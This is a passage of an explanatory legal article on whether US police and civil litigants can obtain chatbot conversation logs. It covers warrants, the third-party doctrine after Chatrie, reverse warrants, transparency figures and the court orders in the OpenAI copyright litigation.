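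Pfefferkorn's argument that the police must "get a warrant" if the Act applies is therefore incomplete. In practice they usually need one for email, but largely because of *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision based on the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. Grok's provider, xAI, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

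Pell and Salgado propose that Congress replace these distinctions with a single warrant requirement for content and define "processing services" to suit modern technology. They would also let courts exclude evidence that the government obtained by breaking certain rules in the SCA. The SCA currently gives defendants no such remedy, so if the police violated it to obtain the worker's chat, she would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment to keep the chat out of her trial.

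## Do police need a warrant to obtain chat logs?

Police probably need a warrant to make an AI company hand over what someone wrote to a chatbot, though the U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. In May, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported that federal courts had apparently not decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. In June, the Court's decision on phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made the argument that they do much stronger. Metadata has weaker protection, and police can often get it with a subpoena.

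### Bank records, phone numbers and email

The Fourth Amendment restricts "searches", so a court first has to decide whether the police conducted one. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that FBI agents had conducted a search by recording a man's calls from a public phone booth. Since then, courts have generally found a search when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. The government usually needs a warrant for such a search in a criminal investigation.

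The third-party doctrine comes from two later cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court said he had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a man had dialed.

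Taken literally, this reasoning would leave almost everything people keep online unprotected, including the warehouse worker's question about her fingers, because she sent it to OpenAI voluntarily and the company's staff may read it. But the Court protected the calls in *Katz* even though the phone company could have listened to them.

The federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee relied on that point in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that the government needed a warrant, because letters and phone calls are private even though the companies carrying them could open or listen to them, and people now use email for the same purposes. It also held that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government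 obtain the content of emails without a warrant.

*Warshak* binds courts in only four states, but the large email companies apply the same rule across the country. Microsoft, for example, requires a warrant or its local equivalent for content and a subpoena for other customer data. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) consider *Warshak* the most important precedent for chat logs because a prompt, like an email, is something a user writes and entrusts to a company.

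### From *Carpenter* to *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Officers investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies, using a court order that required less than probable cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that collecting at least seven days of these records was a search. The Court reasoned that the records revealed far more than checks or phone numbers, and that the suspect hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense because a phone creates them automatically and is hard to live without. The Court called its decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

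*Chatrie* began with a 2019 robbery in which a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. Google had this information because hundreds of millions of people had turned on Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

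On June 29, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to matter. She reasoned that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on how much the police learn.

Two parts of the opinion could help chatbot users. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even though they are on Google's servers. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by choosing to turn the feature on. Google had pressed users to turn it on without explaining how closely it would track them, and almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. In her view, people don't share private information with a company "just by doing the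 ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this was a search but would have relied on property law. Google's agreement called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch concluded that the data belonged to Chatrie and was therefore among the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects.

In the main dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that Google was like the bank in *Miller*, because it used customers' locations for its own advertising and told customers it might share the data with the police. He also complained that the majority had set no clear limit, and asked whether someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments would be private too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

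The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that the warrant's later stages were invalid because they let the police, rather than a judge, choose whose data to examine more closely. The Court also did not change the rule for emergencies, so the police may still act without a warrant when they urgently need to.

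Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the decision. Under the good-faith exception, courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant, even if the warrant is defective. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly apply to him. Similarly, a court might rule that the police violated a chatbot user's rights and still let prosecutors use the chats.

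### Does the reasoning reach a chat log?

A chat history resembles emails and documents more closely than location data does. The worker wrote it herself and can reread or delete it. It also reveals what she was thinking, which a list of places can only suggest. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites experts who warn that chat logs show people's thoughts and intentions with unprecedented clarity. Before *Chatrie*, the privacy lawyers on the panel that Perkins Coie summarized argued that chats are at least as sensitive as the location records in *Carpenter*, and that police can search years of them just as easily.

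Several law firms expect courts to apply *Chatrie* beyond location data. Paul, Weiss does not read the Court's analysis as limited to such data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more a user treats it as her own and the more it reveals about her. But the Court's holding mentions only location information, and the Court listed emails and documents only as examples, so a judge could decline to extend the ruling to chats.

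The government's best argument would be that the worker wanted OpenAI to have her words. Kagan reasoned that Chatrie hadn't really shared his data, because sharing normally means wanting someone else to look at the information or use it. But the worker wrote to ChatGPT because she wanted an answer, just as the customer in *Miller* gave his bank a check because he wanted it to move money. The *Warshak* court similarly said that the bank was the intended recipient of its customer's information, while an email provider only carries messages to someone else. It also suggested that users might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their emails. OpenAI tells users that its staff may read their chats and that it may report them to the police.

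Courts have also disagreed about search queries, which resemble prompts. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the lead opinion from Pennsylvania's Supreme Court concluded that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his Google searches, but it lacked majority support. Alito likewise thinks the third-party doctrine clearly covers search history.

But people who turned on Location History also wanted Google to use their data, to give them traffic updates for their commute and suggest places to visit. The Court still held that they hadn't truly shared their movements. Similarly, the worker wants a program to process her question, but that doesn't mean she wants employees to read it, let alone the police. Google's warning that it might give location data to the authorities didn't change the result in *Chatrie* either, so OpenAI's privacy policy shouldn't decide the question for chats.

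The Court refused to make constitutional protection depend on the percentage of people who use a service, even though only around a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History. About half of US adults now use a chatbot, so the same reasoning could be used against a government argument that people can live without one.

Gorsuch's approach might protect chats too, because ChatGPT users can export and delete their conversations, and OpenAI's terms have long given them ownership of both their prompts and the replies. Even Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented in *Carpenter*, accepted that the third-party doctrine might not apply when a company holds the modern equivalent of a person's own papers.

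On balance, the argument for requiring a warrant is better, at least for ordinary chatbot conversations. It is weaker if the user connects the chatbot to other companies' services. The panelists at the privacy conference warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when a user relies on plug-ins or several AI agents, because so many companies may then have access to the data. For example, if the worker asked a chatbot to book a doctor's appointment through another company's app, that company might keep its own record of her symptoms.

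Police may not need a warrant for metadata, however, because *Smith* is still good law. OpenAI's records of the worker's name, payment details and internet addresses look much like a phone company's records of its customers. These records could show who owned an account and when she used it, but not what she wrote.

### Warrants for a known suspect

Investigators have used chatbot conversations in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. Prosecutors in the case over the fire that destroyed much of Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

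Investigators often seem to get a warrant when they seek chat logs from an AI company. This avoids the risk that a judge will later exclude the evidence, but it gives courts fewer chances to decide whether a warrant is necessary.

In *United States v. Kim*, for example, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, with defrauding investors and obtained a warrant for his ChatGPT records. On June 15, 2026, his lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the warrant, arguing that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his communications with them (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Schofield ordered OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

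She then refused to quash the warrant, as Suarez and Mieczkowski report. She didn't decide whether any of the chats were privileged, but left Kim free to raise the issue later about specific items. Her ruling suggests that a user may struggle to stop a warrant before the company hands over the data, even if he finds out about it in time. It doesn't establish that prosecutors needed a warrant, since they already had one.

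### Copies on a seized phone

Police can bypass the company by searching the suspect's phone. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers generally need a warrant to search a phone, even if they have lawfully arrested its owner. The third-party doctrine doesn't remove the owner's protection here, because the police take the data from her own device.

However, the owner can consent to a search. In one vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police said the suspect gave them his passcode and permission to search his phone. They found conversations in which he asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. If he had refused, they could have applied for a warrant, though courts disagree about when the government can force someone to reveal a passcode.

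The worker's phone might also give police access to her whole ChatGPT history, since the app can load old conversations from OpenAI's servers. Whether a warrant for the phone also covers conversations stored on those servers depends on what the warrant authorizes.

### Reverse warrants: searching for a user by her words

Unlike a conventional warrant, which starts with a suspect, a reverse warrant starts with a fact about the crime and requires a company to find the users who match it. The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* used a place and time. A keyword warrant uses a search term, such as the address of a house that someone burned down. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

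The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data worked in a similar way, but it targeted one person. In 2025, investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared two of his prompts and the replies. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The prompt had nothing to do with the crime, but it was unusual enough to identify a single account.

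That September, investigators obtained a warrant in Maine that described the account using these exchanges. It required OpenAI to disclose the user's name, internet addresses, session histories and other identifying data for April 2025. Pfefferkorn reports in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet and that the government has arrested a suspect.

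Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because investigators already had good reason to suspect the person who wrote the prompts, and anyone else was very unlikely to have typed the same words and received the same long replies. She worries more about future warrants for everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain subject. A keyword warrant for a street address might identify an arsonist, but could also identify a party guest, a taxi driver and someone delivering a pizza.

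If someone attacked the worker's supervisor and the police had no suspect, they might ask OpenAI for every user who had complained about him. The worker would be on the list because she had asked ChatGPT whether to report him to the company, and detectives would also learn about her hand.

A warrant for chats could also reach further than one for search terms. Google can look for an exact phrase, but chatbot companies can use a language model to sort conversations by meaning, as they already do to study how people use their chatbots. In principle, a warrant could cover every user who sounded angry with a supervisor, whatever words they used. A judge would have good reason to refuse such a request.

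There is little law on reverse warrants for prompts, but two decisions on older kinds of reverse warrant suggest what the arguments will be. *People v. Seymour* (2023) concerned a house fire in Denver that killed five people. Police had asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's constitution protects the privacy of search histories. Because searches also involve free expression, it said courts must examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude". It still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

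Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that the privacy part of *Seymour* depends on Colorado law, but the argument about expression comes from the First Amendment and could apply nationwide. They think the First Amendment argument is stronger for prompts than for searches, since people often explain their reasoning to a chatbot at length.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi went further in *United States v. Smith* (2024). It held that geofence warrants are "general warrants", the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was meant to forbid. To find a few phones near a robbery, Google had to search the location records of 592 million accounts, and the police could not name or describe the person they wanted. But this court also let prosecutors use the evidence, because the police had acted in good faith.

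Part of this reasoning could invalidate even the Maine warrant, because OpenAI presumably had to search many people's chats to find the right ones. That seems too strict, since the police learn nothing about an innocent user when a computer checks her chats for a distinctive sentence and finds no match. The better objection to reverse warrants is that they can give the police the names and words of people they have no individual reason to suspect. The Maine investigators, by contrast, were looking for one person they could describe precisely, and they had evidence against him.

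The government argues that reverse warrants are needed because some crimes leave no other lead. Police investigating the Midlothian robbery had witnesses and security footage but still couldn't identify the robber. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid, so courts may still accept this argument if police limit the search carefully.

Companies sometimes resist warrants. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but called this one "grossly overbroad" and argued that it would expose innocent people to scrutiny for political searches. The dispute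 became public only when a court unsealed the records in June 2026.

OpenAI's policy at the time of the Maine warrant required requests to identify the accounts unambiguously. This would give the company a reason to challenge a demand that matched thousands of users, though a court could still order it to comply. The EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court and publish how many they receive.

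### How often governments ask

Governments still make few requests for chatbot data compared with the number of users, but the total is rising fast. OpenAI received 794 requests in the first half of 2026, about 11 times as many as in the second half of 2024. The table shows OpenAI's reported figures for those periods and the second half of 2025, and Anthropic's latest available figures. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure, where the company has published this.

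| Provider and period | Requests for content | Requests for other data | Emergency requests | Process required for content in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) | Warrant |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) | Warrant |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 | Warrant |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 | Warrant, given as an example |
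| Google | No separate figure for Gemini | No separate figure for Gemini | No separate figure for Gemini | Warrant, under its general policy |

One request can cover several accounts. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests. It also disclosed metadata for 307 accounts, so governments learned who users were more often than what they had written.

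OpenAI disclosed data for 83% of the content requests it received in that period and 65% of the other requests. A company may disclose nothing because it rejects a request or because it has no matching data, so these rates don't show how often OpenAI rejects requests.

OpenAI (2026) says it will disclose data to governments only in an emergency or under valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights principles. Outside emergencies, Anthropic promises to comply only with valid legal process, such as "a validly issued subpoena or warrant". This wording doesn't make clear whether Anthropic requires a subpoena or a warrant for a conversation, and the EFF has asked it to be more precise. However, in its report on government requests, Anthropic gives a search warrant as its example of a US demand for content.

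Anthropic also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, the government can make a covered provider keep existing records for 90 days while investigators seek a warrant or other order, and can renew the request for another 90 days, all without a judge's approval. If the worker deleted her chat and the police sent such a request a week later, OpenAI might have to keep the copy it would otherwise have erased within 30 days.

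### Gag orders and national security demands

A user may never hear about a demand for her chats, because the government doesn't have to notify her when it uses a warrant under the Stored Communications Act. Anthropic promises to tell users about requests for their data unless it believes the law forbids notice, and OpenAI has its own notice policy. If a company notifies a user before handing over her chats, she can ask a court to block the demand.

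Under section 2705(b) of the Act, a judge can order the company not to tell anyone about the demand for records. The government must show reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The Act sets no maximum length for these gag orders, though Justice Department policy has generally limited federal prosecutors to a year at a time since 2017.

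National security investigations have separate rules. The FBI can send a company a national security letter without a judge's approval and usually forbid the company to reveal it, though the company can challenge that ban in court. The FBI can use these letters to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and certain other records, but not the content of conversations. The statute that authorizes the letters applies to electronic communication services, so the dispute about whether chatbots fit that definition also affects whether the FBI can use the letters to get chatbot users' records.

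To get the content of an American's chats for foreign intelligence, the government would ordinarily need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. A judge must find probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, though that finding doesn't always require evidence of a crime.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacts for limited periods, was designed to let the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the US without an individual order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves general procedures instead. The government may not target Americans this way, but it can collect their messages when they communicate with a foreign target. This is less likely with a chatbot because there is usually no other person in the conversation, though a foreign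 user's chats might still contain emails or documents from an American.

Companies can publish only rough figures for national security demands. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for 2024. Each range is the lowest the law allows for the type of report the company chose. Because both ranges include zero, the public can't tell whether either company received any demands.

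## Can an opponent in a lawsuit obtain chat logs?

Yes, an opponent can obtain chat logs, usually by requesting them from the user. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence it controls, including chats it can open and download. Getting the logs from the AI company is harder, because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may bar the company from answering a civil subpoena. But a court can order the company to hand over logs when the company itself is being sued. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a judge has ordered OpenAI to hand over about 108 million ChatGPT conversations, nearly all of them with people who have no part in the dispute.

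### Asking the user

Federal rules let each side demand material that is relevant, proportional to the needs of the case, and in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". Many states have similar rules. Control includes a legal right to get the material from someone else, as a federal court in Michigan explained in *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008). In that case, a pager company stored text messages for the city. The court held that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) stopped the company from answering a civil subpoena, but that the city had to authorize the messages' release because its contract let it request them. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas made a party to a lawsuit consent to the release of stored emails.

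Colorado Lawyer applies this reasoning to chatbots and concludes that anyone who can log in and export a chat history controls it.

Suppose the warehouse worker sues her employer for refusing to move her to lighter work. The employer's lawyers could ask for every chat about her hand, her duties or her supervisor. Her own lawyer would search her history and hand over anything relevant, almost certainly including the conversation about her numb fingers. She wouldn't normally have to give the employer's lawyers her password. If she had also told ChatGPT that she spent her weekends gardening, the employer might argue that gardening had caused the numbness. She could object to a demand for her entire history, and a judge could limit it to certain dates or subjects.

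Deleting the chat could make things worse for her. Someone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and courts can penalize people who destroy it. Since she had asked ChatGPT whether to talk to a lawyer, the employer could argue that she already expected a lawsuit when she deleted the conversation.

Only the worker and OpenAI have the chat. If she had emailed her sister about her hand instead, the employer could have asked the sister for a copy.

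She could use the same rules to demand her supervisor's chats about her. Executives' chats have already been used as evidence. *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* (Felz and Seremetis, 2026) describes a March decision by the Delaware Court of Chancery, a leading US business court. The court found that the chief executive of a major gaming company had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement.

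Courts have protected some chats that people wrote to prepare for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner sued for employment discrimination without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to help draft her court filings. The defendants found out and asked for all her AI logs, according to NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026). The court refused in February 2026. It treated the logs as Warner's own analysis of her case and reasoned that using ChatGPT did not amount to showing that analysis to an opponent, according to the law firm Crowell's tracker of such rulings. The worker would find this argument harder to make, because she was asking about her health and hadn't yet decided whether to complain.

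### Twelve cases in the public record

Waldvogel and De Vynck reviewed public records and local news stories and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, *The Washington Post*, 2026). The real number is probably higher, since neither the police nor the parties to a civil suit have to present everything they collect.

One of the cases involved a teenager, identified in court papers as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023. He said their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health, which the companies denied. Defense lawyers put his conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. By late July 2026, his lawyers had settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta.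 One of the lawyers said the logs had "no bearing" on the outcome. Even so, a 15-year-old had lost control of conversations he probably thought nobody else would read. The worker would run a similar risk, because suing over an injury gives the other side a reason to look for everything the plaintiff has said about it.

In a Michigan case, a company sued a former tire salesman for allegedly soliciting its customers after he joined a rival. After several months of discovery, his lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search turned up a chat from after the lawsuit began in which he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still recover an email he had deleted. He then asked whether that was true even with a subpoena. The company argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August, the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld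 information and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees.

Suspects in criminal cases often give the police access to their chats. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the *Post* that "most people consent" when officers ask to look through their phones. The Missouri student who asked ChatGPT about smashed windshields consented, and later pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. In another case, prosecutors got a financial executive's conversations with Claude by searching his devices under a warrant.

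Some criminal cases begin when the AI company reports a user. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had allegedly spent months describing how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

### Subpoenaing the company

If the SCA covers chatbots, it would block a civil subpoena to OpenAI for the worker's chats, as it has long done for email. In 2008, for example, a federal court in Virginia quashed a civil subpoena to AOL because the Act did not allow the company to comply.

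Even without the SCA, a user can ask a judge to block a subpoena. John Recchio did this successfully in New York in June 2026, in *Assini v. Hayward* (also known as *Alpha Tech Lending v. Recchio*). He was the former president of Alpha Tech Lending, according to The Law Reporters, and was defending himself without a lawyer against a suit by the company's founder and others.

In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything Recchio had typed, uploaded or received in ChatGPT while drafting court papers and messages about the case, and for every chat that mentioned them, the company or the dispute. Recchio replied that he had been preparing for litigation. Judge Fischer agreed and quashed the subpoena. She adopted the reasoning of a federal court in Colorado, which had found it reasonable to expect "some privacy and confidentiality" from AI tools even though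 a company collects what people type.

In New York, an opponent can overcome the protection for such material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, according to the National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026).

The ruling has limited value for other users. Fischer is a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow her, and she didn't mention the SCA. She also cited a rule that protects only material prepared "solely" for litigation, but didn't examine whether every chat the plaintiffs wanted met that test. Recchio might have mentioned the company to ChatGPT for some other reason, and a stricter judge could have asked him to separate those conversations from the rest.

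### The order to keep deleted chats

In *Assini*, OpenAI was an outsider holding one man's records. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI is the defendant, and its users are the outsiders.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. Other news organizations and some authors have brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling the cases together. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most disputes about evidence.

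Users' chats might help the plaintiffs show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, which they call regurgitation. The chats might also support OpenAI's defense of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, by showing that most people use ChatGPT for other things.

In January 2025, the *Times* and a group of newspapers led by the *Daily News* asked Wang to make OpenAI keep every chat, including those that users had deleted. She refused at first and told the two sides to discuss the privacy and technical problems. On May 13, after the newspapers renewed their request, she ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted from then on, including chats that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

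The order stopped the scheduled deletion of chats from the free version of ChatGPT and the Plus, Pro and Team plans, and of ordinary API traffic. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers with zero data retention.

The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their conversations. In a filing on May 23, OpenAI (2025) called this speculation. It compared the demand to making Google stop all Gmail users from deleting emails in case some had sent copies of a copyrighted article. It added that, by the newspapers' estimate, at most 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

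OpenAI proposed testing the newspapers' theory with two random, anonymized samples, one of chats it normally kept and one that also included chats it would normally have deleted. Experts could then see whether regurgitation was more common in the second sample. This seems a sensible test, and it would have required OpenAI to keep far less than everything. The newspapers rejected the offer.

On June 26, Stein refused to overturn Wang's order, Law360 reported. The obligation to keep newly deleted chats lasted until September 26. For more than four months, then, deleting a ChatGPT conversation hid it from the user but left it on OpenAI's servers.

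### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was over which chats the plaintiffs could read. OpenAI compresses old conversations for long-term storage and said it couldn't search their text without first decompressing them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The news organizations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. In August 2025, they gave OpenAI a list of the conversations they wanted.

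According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. It therefore contains none of the conversations saved by the 2025 preservation order. That could change. By January 2026, the news organizations were demanding that OpenAI retrieve deleted chats too, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

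In October 2025, the two sides disagreed about the terms of their agreement. The news organizations expected all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI said it had only offered to search them. It proposed to look for keywords and for strings of words that also appeared in the plaintiffs' articles, and to hand over the matches. For the rest, it would provide only its classifiers' labels, which would show how people use ChatGPT without revealing what they wrote.

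If the news organizations' estimates were right, OpenAI's search would have found between 200 and 1,200 relevant conversations. On November 7, Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. In December, she refused to reconsider and directed OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it.

If OpenAI had 20 billion stored conversations, the low end of the "tens of billions" mentioned in court, and the sample was random, any one conversation would have had a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 500 stored conversations would have had about a 40% chance that at least one was included.

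Anthropic has also handed over conversations in a copyright suit. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California court ordered the company to produce a sample of five million records. Wang treated that order as a precedent, though OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample.

### How OpenAI removed names, and what it left

Before producing the logs, OpenAI ran them through its de-identification tool, which removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. The tool isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as a medical history or a business plan. In December, OpenAI (2025) emphasized this limitation when it asked Stein to overturn Wang's order.

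De-identified text can still reveal who wrote it. In 2006, AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI cited this example in its litigation with the *Times*.

A protective order reduces this risk by limiting who can see the logs and what they can do with them. Such orders typically let the lawyers, their experts and the court use confidential evidence only for the lawsuit, and usually require the parties to file it under seal and return or destroy it afterwards. So the supervisor, who might recognize the worker's story, shouldn't be able to read it, and a newspaper's lawyers would have little reason to find out who she was. However, each extra copy of the logs gives someone another chance to steal or mishandle them.

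### Why the judges found this sufficient

Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere", but thought the logs were safe enough to produce because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI had de-identified it, and the protective order applied. She also found that even conversations unrelated to the news were relevant, because they could support OpenAI's fair use defense.

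Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. A district judge overturns this kind of order only for a clear mistake, not because he would have ruled differently. Stein found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found no rule requiring her to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

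OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court set aside an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped calls. The lower court had not limited the order to relevant calls, even though hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings. Stein thought those people had a much stronger privacy interest than ChatGPT users, because the government had recorded them secretly and perhaps illegally. ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep the chats.

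That distinction is fair, but users who chose to tell OpenAI something didn't choose to tell a newspaper's lawyers. OpenAI also had a good answer to the point about numbers, which was that reducing the sample from billions to 20 million does nothing for the people whose conversations are in it. These users weren't parties to the case and had no opportunity to object. In *Rajaratnam*, the appeals court had also said that a protective order wasn't enough because it didn't prevent the first disclosure.

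OpenAI also complained of a double standard. Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over logs from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal tool, which uses OpenAI's models. In May 2025, she had also told the parties to study OpenAI's API traffic using classifiers and other information that didn't reveal what people wrote.

The best argument for full production is that a plaintiff shouldn't have to trust the defendant to search its own records. OpenAI would have controlled the software and decided what counted as a match, and the plaintiffs couldn't have checked what it missed. But Wang could have exposed fewer strangers' conversations by having a neutral expert run the search, or by letting the plaintiffs test it on a much smaller sample.

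OpenAI's December brief relied on the rules of discovery and users' general privacy interests, and didn't invoke the SCA. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a judge in the same court relied on the SCA to refuse to make YouTube hand over users' private videos. Another AI company could still argue that the SCA protects chats in the same way.

### From 20 million to 108 million

In February 2026, Wang told OpenAI to explain a newly alleged collection of chat logs, according to Whitford (2026) in *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes*. On March 9, she ordered the company to produce two more sets, one of 78 million logs and one of 10 million (order quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). With the first 20 million, the total is about 108 million.

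The additional logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They may therefore contain more reproduced text than later logs. Wang told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the two sides were due to discuss the privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference. The people who wrote the chats had no way to take part.

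On July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled the evidence. They allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that some deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they had chosen with others, then removed so much text that the sample was "unusable". OpenAI had already denied going back on an agreement to produce the full sample, and has said it compresses logs because of their volume.

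The plaintiffs' complaint about missing text and OpenAI's warning that private details remained could both be right. Software that deletes names could remove the bylines and names of quoted sources that help identify a news article, but leave in a user's description of an illness.

The motion also accuses OpenAI of concealing for two years that it could search its logs for the plaintiffs' articles. If true, OpenAI could have found the relevant chats much earlier, perhaps before anyone asked for 20 million. The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample "for any purpose" and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial regurgitation. They also want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. An AI company that follows its ordinary deletion schedule during a lawsuit may therefore face penalties for destroying evidence, which gives it a reason to keep users'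 chats longer.

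## Is talking to a chatbot like talking to a lawyer or a therapist?

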